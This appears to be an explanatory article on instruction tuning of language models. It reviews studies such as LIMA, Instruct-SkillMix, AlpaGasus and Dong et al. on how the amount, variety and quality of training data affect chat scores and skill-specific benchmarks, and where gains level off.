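# Evaluation breadth and data-scaling saturation in instruction tuning

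## What does instruction tuning change, and how is the result tested?

To make an AI assistant, a developer first pretrains a language model on a very large body of general text. This produces a base model, which predicts how a piece of text continues. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model further on pairs of prompts and answers until it replies to requests instead of continuing them. Most assistants then go through other stages that are not part of instruction tuning, such as preference training (where the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better) and reinforcement learning.

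Researchers disagree about how many examples instruction tuning needs. In 2023 the LIMA experiment showed that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can make a good chat model. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger open training sets for two families of assistants from the Allen Institute for AI, with 326,153 examples for Tülu 2 (2023) and 939,344 for Tülu 3 (2024).

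Some later sets are larger still. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of about 3.16 million examples, mostly from open datasets, for a model small enough to run on a user's own device. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) puts NVIDIA's open Llama-Nemotron mixture at more than 40 million, but the recipe it belongs to includes reinforcement learning, so the part for instruction tuning may be smaller. By contrast, *PLLuM* (2025) reports 57,940 examples for a family of Polish models. Ivison and colleagues needed about half an hour on one H100 chip to train on 10,000 examples, and 62 hours on eight of them for 2.5 million. If a thousand examples are enough, most of that extra computation is wasted, but whether they are enough depends a good deal on how one tests the finished model.

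### From continuing text to answering

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, from January 2022, illustrates the change with a prompt that asks for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, a base model, responded with four more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, began its answer with "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation because the prompt could easily appear in a list of exercises on a web page, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of Internet text, not to do what the text requests.

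OpenAI followed InstructGPT's supervised stage with preference training, so InstructGPT doesn't show the effect of the supervised stage alone. Google's FLAN had only the supervised stage, and its base model failed in the same way. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked that base model to translate "The dog runs." into French. It continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Instruction tuning trains the model to answer "Le chien court."

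*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models respond to a question by repeating it, inventing further questions, adding background, or answering it in a way that people do not much like. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the base model Llama-2-7B with a copy tuned on LIMA's data, and an automatic judge preferred the base model's answer on 2.4% of prompts.

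Word by word, the change is smaller than that figure suggests. Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-chat, a tuned model, answer 1,000 prompts. At each token (a word or piece of a word), they checked how the base model ranked the tuned model's choice, given the same preceding text. That choice was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens that shifted were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". Llama-2-chat also had preference training, but the share of clearly shifted tokens was just as low, between 5% and 7%, in two models that had only supervised training.

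Hewitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into such percentages. A weak chess engine might make the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but finding the right 5% to change could still be very hard.

Behaviour is how a model tends to respond to a request, including its format, tone, length and refusals. Capability is what the model can get right, scored against a correct answer. GPT-3's reply about the moon landing was a failure of behaviour, and on its own it does not show whether GPT-3 could correctly answer a question about what happened in 1969.

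### The training loss

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, set out the usual procedure. They join each prompt and its answer into one sequence of tokens, with a marker before the user's part, another before the assistant's part, and an end-of-text marker after the answer. The model predicts every token from the ones before it, and the loss adds up its errors on the answer alone:

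L = −Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

In this formula, tⱼ is the j-th token and p is the probability the model gives it based on the earlier tokens. The factor mⱼ is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. An answer token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss. The earlier answer tokens always come from the written answer rather than the model's own output, so the model learns to predict each token from a correct beginning.

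Pretraining uses the same formula with every mⱼ set to 1. Hewitt and colleagues write the loss for instruction tuning as −log p(answer | prompt), averaged over the examples. Apart from the averaging, this is the same quantity, since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Leaving the prompt out of the loss is a convention, but not a settled one. Hewitt and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shi and colleagues in which training on both prompt and answer did better.

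The loss formula has no term for quality. It gives every token equal weight, whether the token is part of an opening pleasantry or the answer to an arithmetic problem. The loss alone therefore does not determine whether a model learns style or substance from its data.

An example is either one prompt with its answer or a whole conversation, which Wang and colleagues also count as one example. Examples vary a lot in length. The average answer in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that chatbot users shared, is more than eleven times as long as the average answer in FLAN V2, which researchers built from older language-processing datasets.

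An epoch is one pass through the training set. Ivison and colleagues train for two epochs at every dataset size, while Hewitt and colleagues tried between 5 and 20 epochs on their 1,030-example version of LIMA's data. Twenty epochs on that set amount to 20,600 training examples, counting repeats, slightly more than the 20,000 from two epochs on a set of 10,000. A small dataset therefore doesn't necessarily mean little training.

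### Chat metrics

A chat metric scores the overall quality of open-ended answers, which have no answer key. People can do the scoring, but many studies instead use an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two.

The most common chat metric in this literature is AlpacaEval. Its 805 prompts come from five earlier collections, and prompts of this kind range from programming help to creative writing. For each prompt, the judge sees two answers in random order, one from the model under test and one from a fixed reference model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the reference. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and OpenAI's older Davinci-003 as the reference. Hewitt and colleagues used their own LIMA-tuned model as the reference, so a win rate of 50% in their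 work means parity with that model. AlpacaEval 2 adds a correction for length because judges tend to prefer long answers.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and the judge scores every answer from 1 to 10. For Arena-Hard, the judge again compares each answer with a reference model's, using 500 difficult prompts that the benchmark's makers selected from those users typed into the website Chatbot Arena.

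All three measure a narrow range of qualities, even when their prompts are varied. An AlpacaEval comparison yields only a preference for one of two answers. Calculation errors, a friendly tone, tidy lists and length all affect that preference, and the win rate combines 805 such preferences into one number. If more data improved a model's arithmetic without changing its style, the win rate would rise only to the extent that the prompts required arithmetic and the judge detected the mistakes.

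### Tests with correct answers

The other kind of test has an answer key or a condition that a program can check. The question counts below come from Ivison and colleagues, except the count for IFEval, which they did not use.

| Test | What the model has to do | Basis of the score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose the right option in questions on 57 subjects | Share correct | 14,042 |
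| GSM8K | Solve grade-school mathematics word problems | Final number | 1,319 |
| BBH | Solve 23 kinds of hard reasoning task | Share correct, averaged over tasks | 6,511 |
| TyDiQA | Answer questions in many languages from a given passage | Word overlap with the right answer | 5,077 |
| HumanEval | Write a Python function from a description | Whether the code works | 148 |
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a given Wikipedia article | Word overlap with the right answer | 10,570 |
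| IFEval | Obey checkable instructions, such as a length limit | Share obeyed | about 500 |

For HumanEval, Ivison and colleagues report "pass@10", an estimate of how often at least one of ten attempts works. This is much more lenient than scoring a single attempt.

A model's behaviour can still affect its score on a test with an answer key. In pilot runs, Ivison and colleagues found that models often gave the right SQuAD answer in a long-winded way, which lowered the overlap score. They therefore put three solved questions into every prompt to show the format. Without these examples, a model could improve its SQuAD score merely by learning to be brief. IFEval doesn't fit neatly into either kind of test, since a program checks the result but much of what it checks is format. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists it with AlpacaEval 2 under instruction following.

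### Broad averages

A broad average is the mean of a model's scores on several tests of different skills. Ivison and colleagues give seven scores for Llama 2 7B after training on the Tülu 2 set. In the order MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, TyDiQA, HumanEval, SQuAD, AlpacaEval, the calculation is:

(50.0 + 22.7 + 45.1 + 54.0 + 33.1 + 86.9 + 54.4) / 7 = 49.5

The average combines shares of correct answers, overlap scores and a win rate, which are different kinds of measures. Each test has a weight of one seventh, so HumanEval's 148 problems count for as much as MMLU's 14,042 questions, and a gain of seven points on any one test raises the average by one point.

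Tests whose scores vary more between models also have more influence on the average. Ivison and colleagues compared eleven models, each trained on about 326,000 examples selected in a different way. The models' MMLU scores ranged from 45.7 to 53.1, which can move the broad average by about one point. Their scores on AlpacaEval, a chat metric included in the same average, ranged from 5.6 to 59.4, which can move it by nearly eight points.

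Papers commonly average scores from several tests. Wang and colleagues average six scores, including AlpacaEval. Lambert and colleagues average twelve, including AlpacaEval 2 and a safety score that is the mean of six tests. Because these averages combine different scores, one paper's average is no guide to what another's should be.

### What "more data" can mean

Measuring the effect of more data requires a size series, which is a set of models trained the same way on increasing amounts of data and given the same tests. Ivison and colleagues built one with 10,000 to 2.5 million examples, all from a single pool. LIMA and Tülu 3 don't form a size series because their base models, data sources and tests all differ. Even a proper series changes more than the amount of data, since with two epochs at every size, a set 250 times as large also requires 250 times as many training steps.

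Saturation, or a plateau, is the point in a size series after which more data brings no gain that the test can detect. Saturation depends on the test, so one series of models could level off on AlpacaEval while still improving on GSM8K.

"More data" can mean more examples, more tasks or more varied prompts, and each can increase without the others. Adding 10,000 sums to a dataset that already contains sums increases the number of examples but adds no new task. Replacing 1,000 similar prompts with 1,000 dissimilar ones adds variety while the number of examples stays the same.

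With FLAN, Wei and colleagues partly separated the effects of adding task types, datasets and instruction wordings. They grouped their datasets by task type, held out three groups for testing, and trained on between one and seven of the others. Scores on the held-out types rose with each added group except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. Using four datasets per group instead of one improved performance by almost 10% on average, while using ten instruction wordings per dataset instead of one made very little difference. The separation is incomplete because a new dataset adds both examples and a task, and rewording an instruction adds much less variety than asking for a different task. Still, the results suggest that the number of examples alone doesn't adequately describe a training set.

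The large open sets have grown in several of these ways at once. Tülu 2 has 326,153 examples, of which 1,018 are nearly all of LIMA's data. The rest include code, worked reasoning and questions about scientific papers. Judging by the sources that Ivison and colleagues list, mathematics and code make up about half of the Tülu 3 set, so the increase from 1,000 examples to 939,344 was also a shift towards training for particular skills.

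## How many examples does a good chat score need?

The claim that a thousand examples are enough starts with one experiment in *LIMA* (2023). Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on exactly 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Their superficial alignment hypothesis was that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it a format for talking to users. If that is right, a small set of good examples should be enough.

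### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues took 400 questions with their answers from the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum. They wrote 200 more examples themselves and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style. For instance, they accepted only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person.

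The test used 300 new prompts. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer next to another model's and chose the better one, or marked neither as significantly better. LIMA's answer won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. Workers preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's in the other 57%.

The rival chatbots had different base models, and most had gone through further stages of training, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of the number of examples. Zhou and colleagues held the base model fixed in one comparison by also tuning LLaMA 65B on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples whose answers Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model. People tended to prefer LIMA's answers to the Alpaca model's, but the two training sets differ in the source of their answers and the care put into them, as well as in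 size.

Zhou and colleagues rated 50% of LIMA's answers to 50 test prompts as excellent and 12% as failures. Most of those prompts resembled a training example in format. On 20 prompts that did not, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed. These results are slightly worse, but they suggest that LIMA had not merely learned a few templates. The researchers wrote most of the test prompts and part of the training set. They worked in two separate groups, but they acknowledge that the groups had been in contact and that some shared assumptions are visible in the data.

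The thousand examples contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 live chats LIMA failed to follow the request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model, producing the 1,030-example version that Hewitt and colleagues later used. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Including six particular training examples also made a large difference to answers that need a complex structure. So more data helped LIMA a lot when it covered something the first thousand examples had left out.

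### Quantity, variety and quality

The evidence for a plateau comes from a smaller experiment in the LIMA paper, since LIMA itself was trained at only one dataset size. Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7B LLaMA model on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange data, the largest 16 times the size of the smallest. Each model answered every test prompt five times, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The average grade stayed flat as the training set grew.

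The tests of variety and quality used the same model and judge, with 2,000 examples each time. Filtered Stack Exchange data beat wikiHow data, which also has good answers but only "how to" prompts. The filtered data also beat unfiltered Stack Exchange data by about 0.5 points, a sizeable gain on a six-point scale. No increase in quantity produced a similar gain.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that response quality depends more on varied prompts and good answers than on quantity alone. They acknowledge that Stack Exchange and wikiHow may differ in ways other than variety. The quantity result comes from one data source, one 7B model and one judge, a narrower basis than its influence would suggest. Stack Exchange covers many subjects, but every example is a forum question with a well-liked reply.

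The flat curve could also hide gains in correctness, because none of the six grade descriptions given to GPT-3.5 Turbo includes accuracy. They define the grades by relevance, clarity, completeness and detail, and reserve the top grade for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists.

### Instruct-SkillMix

A plateau also appeared with a very different kind of data. For *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write the entire training set. They first asked it to list the topics that come up in instructions, then the skills and query types that belong to each topic. For each example, they drew two skills and a query type at random and asked for a prompt that needs both skills, together with a good answer. Critical thinking combined with literature, for instance, produced a request from an English teacher planning a unit on American fiction. With 500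 skills there are about 125,000 possible pairs, so the prompts rarely resemble each other. A set of 4,000 examples cost less than $600.

Kaur and colleagues then tuned several base models on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of these examples. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are win rates against GPT-4-Turbo, corrected for response length.

| Base model | Test | Before tuning | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
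| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | – | 38.3 | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| | MT-Bench | – | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.16 |
| | GSM8K | 38.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | – | 27.8 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| | MT-Bench | – | 7.15 | 7.18 | 7.09 |
| | GSM8K | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | AlpacaEval 2 | – | 22.7 | 22.8 | 23.1 |
| | MT-Bench | – | 6.71 | 6.73 | 6.29 |
| | GSM8K | 22.7 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 30.9 |

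Mistral-7B did not improve on either chat metric after the first 1,000 examples. Kaur and colleagues call this early saturation and attribute it to the efficiency of their data. On held-out prompts, the tuned model's win rate against GPT-4, its teacher, approached 50% with 4,000 examples. At that point the judge picks each model's answer about equally often, so training on more of GPT-4's answers adds little, and the model starts to overfit.

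This explanation is plausible for prompts like those the pipeline produces. But on AlpacaEval's prompts, Mistral-7B was still well below 50%, so better training data could presumably have raised its score. The explanation also seems to fit the weaker base models poorly. LLaMA-2-13B stayed at about 23% at all three dataset sizes, and LLaMA-2-7B stayed between 13.8% and 15.8%. It would be surprising if either had matched GPT-4 on the held-back prompts, so their plateaus probably have more to do with the base model than with the teacher.

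LLaMA-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 15 points between 1,000 and 4,000 examples and had not leveled off at the largest size. Its MT-Bench score hardly moved, so the two chat metrics lead to opposite conclusions about the same three models.

The choice of judge can have a similar effect. Kaur and colleagues had two judges score Mistral models trained on an earlier version of the dataset, which was built on skills that GPT-4-Turbo had extracted from existing training sets. The win rates were 27.5, 31.6 and 29.8 with GPT-4 as judge, and 38.5, 38.3 and 44.2 with Claude 3 Opus. Someone using only GPT-4's scores would stop at 2,000 examples, but Claude's scores are highest at 4,000.

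Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, did not track AlpacaEval scores. Mistral-7B's GSM8K score fell as the data grew and ended six points below that of the untuned base model. LLaMA-2-13B improved at every step, although its AlpacaEval score was flat. LLaMA-3-8B stayed within about a point, even as its win rate climbed steeply. On MMLU, none of the three models varied by more than a point across the three dataset sizes. Meta's own assistant version of LLaMA-3-8B scored 76.1 on GSM8K, compared with 51.1 for the best Instruct-SkillMix model, although its AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 22.9% was only about half as high.

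Other changes to the data affected chat scores far more than quadrupling its size did for Mistral-7B. When Kaur and colleagues generated the data with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4-Turbo, Mistral-7B's win rate with 1,000 examples was 25.5% rather than 38.3%. When they replaced a fifth of the answers in the 2,000-example set with deliberately sloppy ones, the win rate dropped from 36.2% to 24.6%. The same substitution in the earlier version of the dataset lowered it from 31.6% to 0.8%. Because chat scores depend so much on who writes the answers, the number of examples alone is a poor predictor of them.

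### Small subsets that beat the full set

Beyond a plateau, several studies report that training on a small part of a dataset produces a better chat model than training on all of it. Most use the Alpaca dataset, which has well-known defects, including wrong answers, empty answers and nonsensical instructions.

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 answers from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples rated 4.5 or higher and trained 7B and 13B LLaMA models on them, using the same settings and number of epochs as for the full set. GPT-4, which judged each pair of answers in both orders, preferred the models trained on less data on all four sets of test prompts. Three people who compared the 13B models on 160 prompts also preferred the one trained on filtered data, which had 63 wins, 33 losses and 64 ties by majority vote.

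*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used a cruder rule that also works, selecting the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. Compared with training on all of Alpaca, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-2-7B from 2.7% to 3.2% and that of Mistral-7B from 3.4% to 7.1%. In a human study with 425 judgements, the Llama-2-7B model trained on the longest answers had a 71% win rate against the one trained on the full set.

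LLM judges tend to favor long answers, which could explain this result. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by telling human raters to ignore length and, separately, by forcing the full-Alpaca model to write longer answers. The preference held in both checks. Kaur and colleagues, though, found that correcting for length reversed the ranking when they trained Mistral-7B on a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. Before the correction, the 1,000 longest examples beat a random 5,200 by 12.8% to 8.7%. After it, the random examples led by 11.1% to 10.1%.

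Zhao and colleagues also changed the training settings along with the data. For the two 7B models, they trained on the 1,000 examples for 15 epochs with texts of up to 2,048 tokens, but trained on the full set for 3 epochs with texts cut off at 512 tokens. They took the first settings from earlier work on small sets and the second from earlier work on large ones, which is reasonable if the aim is to give each set its usual treatment. But the gap between the models can't then be attributed to selection alone.

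The method of Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, needs no outside model to rate the answers. For each example, they find the most similar other example in the dataset and measure how well the base model predicts the answer with and without that neighbour in the prompt:

MIWV = L(answer | neighbour, prompt) − L(answer | prompt)

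Here L is the average loss per answer token, and MIWV stands for Model Instruction Weakness Value. A high value means the neighbour made the answer harder to predict. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in the model that training could repair. A high value can also mean that the dataset contains nothing similar to the example, so the ranking also favours unusual prompts.

When trained on the top 1% of Alpaca (520 examples), Llama-2-7B won more comparisons than it lost against the model trained on the full set, by a margin of 12.7% of the prompts. The original LLaMA-7B did about as well. Jiang and colleagues trained that model for three epochs in batches of 128, so 520 examples amount to about 12 parameter updates, against more than 1,200 for the full set. The model probably didn't learn much in 12 updates. Brief training is probably enough to produce a decent chat style, and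 longer training on Alpaca's short and often faulty answers makes the style worse.

All of these experiments compare selected data with unselected data. The full Alpaca set consists of the 9,229 examples that Chen and colleagues kept and the 42,773 they discarded. Their main result is therefore that adding the discarded examples lowered the chat score. We can't tell from this result how adding 42,773 examples as good as the ones they kept would have affected the score.

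In two studies, chat scores kept improving beyond 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues drew random samples of 3,000 and 6,000 from their 9,229 filtered examples, which kept the quality constant. The model trained on all 9,229 did best on all four sets of prompts, and about 6,000 filtered examples were needed to match the full unfiltered dataset. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the margin grew from 12.7% of prompts with 520 examples to 21.4% with 2,600 and 24.8% with 7,800, even though the added examples ranked lower. They saw the same steady rise with Llama-2-13B and with a second dataset.

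Random subsets would be the cleanest test of quantity, but the results conflict. Jiang and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B always did worse when trained on a random 1% to 15% of Alpaca than on the whole set. Kaur and colleagues found the reverse with Mistral-7B, which scored higher with a random 5,200 examples than with the full 52,002, both after correction for length (11.1% versus 8.6%) and on MT-Bench (6.86 versus 6.45). The two studies used different base models, answers and judging, so it is not clear which difference explains the conflict.

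There is also no strong reason to think that these methods all find the same subset of good examples. The ChatGPT grader rated most of the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers 3.5, so the AlpaGasus rule would have rejected them. When two rules select mostly different examples and both beat the full set, the simplest explanation is that the full set is easy to beat. The discarded examples were still useful for some purposes. The AlpaGasus models scored slightly higher than the full-data models on BBH, HumanEval and a reading test, but about two points lower on MMLU (38.8 against 40.9 for the 7B model and 46.1 against 47.9 for the 13B).

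### Recent size series

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 found plateaus at even smaller sizes. *SFT-TA* (2025) tunes models for thematic analysis, the task of identifying recurring themes in a body of text. With training sets of 100, 200, 300, 600 and 900 examples, the win rate rose mainly up to 300, and larger sets mostly made the results more consistent from run to run. That is believable for a single task with a fixed form of output, but it offers little guidance on how many examples a general assistant needs.

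*Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) trained the base version of Qwen 3 8B on 100 random examples from a cleaned copy of Alpaca. The model's win rate on a 300-prompt version of AlpacaEval was 12.0%, against 12.2% with the full dataset. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of tests with correct answers, it scored 40.8 with the 100 examples and 42.6 with the full dataset. The paper repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and another dataset, UltraChat, but the win rates were 0.0% for 100 random examples and 0.3% for all 200,000, too low to show whether the extra data helped.

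A chat score may also peak and then decline as more data is added. Jiang and colleagues saw this on some of their individual test sets once they selected a large enough share of the data. *RICo* (2025) reports a similar curve for LLaMA3.1-8B, though for an average over several benchmarks, which was highest with 15% of Alpaca. Both teams ranked the examples and added the best ones first, so average quality fell as quantity rose. The score peaks when the remaining examples would do more harm than good. With a better pool of data, the peak would presumably come later or not at all.

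*From Real to Synthetic* (2025) avoids this problem by using random subsets of a single pool of a million synthetic examples, designed to be both varied and demanding. The subsets start at 100,000 examples and double in size. LLaMA-3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose consistently as the training set grew, and Qwen-2.5-7B followed a similar trend. This is the clearest counterexample to the LIMA curve, because an LLM judge again scores open-ended answers and data quality stays the same throughout.

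*Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) compares several large instruction sets on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard and finds that a larger set does not necessarily produce better results, particularly on harder prompts. A model trained on OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million examples, reached a win rate of only 12.9% on AlpacaEval 2. But these sets come from different makers, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between LIMA and Alpaca.

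The rising curve in *From Real to Synthetic* and the flat one in LIMA may both be right. A larger random sample from a pool with many kinds of prompt adds new kinds, whereas a larger sample of Stack Exchange adds mostly more of the same. Zhou and colleagues explained their plateau this way. The judges also differ, since AlpacaEval 2 compares each answer with one from a strong model, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had only six grades to give. Separating these causes would require scoring both series with both judges. The rising series also begins at a hundred times the size of LIMA's training set, so it does not show how much of the final score the first thousand examples would have produced.

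## Which single skills keep improving with more examples?

The direct way to find out which skills gain from extra data is to train on one skill at a time and test that skill, because a single chat score can't separate them. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did this for mathematics, code and chat in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*. They concluded that mathematics and code keep improving with more data while general chat ability levels off after about a thousand examples, though the contrast is less clear in their own numbers.

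### Mathematics, code and chat

Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA base models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters for three epochs on one dataset at a time, using from 1/256 of the dataset to all of it. The mathematics dataset contains worked solutions to grade-school word problems, the code dataset is Code Alpaca, a programming counterpart of Alpaca, and the chat dataset consists of ShareGPT conversations. The table shows how the smallest and largest models scored on the test for each skill after training on that skill's dataset.

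| Skill and test | | 1/256 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Examples | 430 | 1,720 | 6,883 | 27,535 | 110,142 |
| | 7B | 12.7 | 22.7 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 49.1 |
| | 33B | 29.2 | 44.6 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| Code (HumanEval) | Examples | 78 | 312 | 1,251 | 5,005 | 20,022 |
| | 7B | 5.5 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 18.4 |
| | 33B | 14.0 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
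| Chat (MT-Bench) | Examples | 336 | 1,344 | 5,378 | 21,515 | 86,060 |
| | 7B | 4.00 | 5.11 | 5.61 | 5.85 | 5.88 |
| | 33B | 2.30 | 5.99 | 6.17 | 6.66 | 6.63 |

Mathematics scores rise with each increase in data, but the 33B model makes most of its progress early. Going from 430 to 6,883 examples adds 25 points, and the next sixteenfold increase adds only 3.3. Its MT-Bench score rises from 6.17 to 6.63 over the same range of fractions. For this model, it is hard to argue that mathematics keeps improving while chat does not.

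The mathematics dataset also has only about 7,500 different questions, with roughly 15 solutions to each. If the solutions are spread fairly evenly, a random quarter of the set already includes nearly every question, so the final fourfold increase mostly adds alternative solutions. The curve might have stayed steeper with new questions.

For code, Dong and colleagues describe an irregular curve for the 7B and 13B models and a roughly log-linear one for the 33B model, where each fourfold increase in data adds a similar number of points. They suggest that Code Alpaca and HumanEval contain different kinds of problems, and that only the 33B model transfers what the two have in common. Chance could explain the irregularity just as well. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 7B model's dip from 12.2 to 11.6 is a difference of one problem.

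Dong and colleagues write in their abstract that general abilities "plateau after roughly a thousand samples", but their main text describes a curve that rises almost steadily and slows after about 1/64 of the data, or 1,344 conversations. The scores fit the main text better. The 7B model gained 0.77 points between 1,344 conversations and the full set, about 40% of its total gain in the series. The curve looks flat only from about 21,500 conversations.

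The gains were specific to the skill. After training on all 86,060 conversations, the 7B model scored 11.1 on GSM8K, lower than its score after training on 430 mathematics solutions. The gains on GSM8K also carried over only weakly to harder mathematics problems. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions for high-school students, the 7B model's score rose from 2.0 to 4.4, while its GSM8K score nearly quadrupled.

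Dong and colleagues tested three more skills with the 7B model. They used datasets of a few thousand examples each and trained on between an eighth and all of the data. More data helped in every case. The score for recognising names in text rose from 81.8 to 90.6, and the score for German-to-English translation rose from 41 to 50.

### Mixing the three datasets

Developers of general assistants train on many skills at once, so Dong and colleagues also combined equal fractions of the three sets. With 1/256 of the data, training on the mixture produced better scores than training on each set separately. The 33B model scored 36.5 rather than 29.2 on GSM8K, and 4.58 rather than 2.30 on MT-Bench. With all the data, the mixture produced lower scores on all three tests, slightly lower for mathematics (56.7 against 57.9) but much lower for code (18.9 against 26.8).

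Their explanation is that different sources help each other when data are scarce, and that the other sources act as noise when a skill has plenty of its own data. The benefit when data are scarce could also be due to longer training. At 1/256, the mixture contains 844 examples and the chat set alone only 336, so the mixed model trains for about two and a half times as many steps. The 33B model scored below the 7B model on MT-Bench after training on 336 conversations, which suggests that the 33B model needed more training.

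In a further experiment, Dong and colleagues found that mathematics and chat skills improved largely independently. When they kept all the chat data and increased the mathematics and code data from 1/256 to the full amount, the 7B model's GSM8K score rose from 16.5 to 47.5, while its MT-Bench score stayed between 5.76 and 5.84. When they kept all the mathematics and code data and increased the chat data, MT-Bench rose from 4.69 to 5.76 and GSM8K barely changed.

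Code and chat overlap more, because many ShareGPT conversations are about programming. Dong and colleagues removed the conversations about code or mathematics, leaving 63,000 of the 86,000. With this smaller chat set in the full mixture, the 7B model's HumanEval score rose from 14.6 to 17.7, so some of the conflict seems to come from examples that cover the same skill in a different style.

### A power law for single skills

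Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, with smaller datasets and more model families. They trained Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier where a dataset ran out, and also tested the models with no training examples. The four skills were school mathematics, coding, following checkable instructions, and answering "multihop" questions. A multihop question, such as which government post the actress in a certain film later held, requires more than one fact.

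Scores rose with more data for every skill, and Raghavendra and colleagues fitted each curve with a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants estimated for each model and dataset. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^(1/b), so a larger b means a flatter curve. The table gives b and, in brackets, the effect of a tenfold increase in data.

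| Training data (test) | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7.66 (×1.35) | 4.97 (×1.59) | 5.47 (×1.52) |
| SubQA (multihop questions) | 7.77 (×1.34) | 7.75 (×1.35) | 9.39 (×1.28) |
| StarCoder Self-Align (coding) | 23.43 (×1.10) | 17.47 (×1.14) | 7.11 (×1.38) |
| Conifer (instruction following) | 11.90 (×1.21) | 9.28 (×1.28) | 10.00 (×1.26) |
| Dolly (instruction following) | 21.12 (×1.12) | 15.15 (×1.16) | 14.54 (×1.17) |

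The formula can only describe a limited stretch of the curve. If b = 5, close to the value for Mistral-7B on mathematics, and a model scores 20% after 100 examples, each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by 1.58. The formula gives 32% at 1,000 examples, 50% at 10,000 and 80% at 100,000. It reaches 100% at 312,500 examples and then exceeds it, which is impossible. It also gives a score of zero with no examples, regardless of what the base model can do.

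The results of Dong and colleagues suggest where that stretch ends for mathematics. Under a power law, every fourfold increase in data should multiply the score by the same factor. For their 7B model, the factors were 1.79, 1.58, 1.21 and 1.13, so the gains were shrinking well before the score neared 100%. Raghavendra and colleagues stopped at 7,500 mathematics examples, too few to show much of this slowdown.

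A model with a high b can still improve with more data. On coding, the fitted curve for Llama-3-8B rises from about 33% at 100 examples to 40% at 10,000, and the curve for Llama-2-7B rises from about 8% to 14%. The two models gain about the same number of points, but b is 23 for Llama-3-8B and 7 for Llama-2-7B because Llama-3-8B started from a much higher score.

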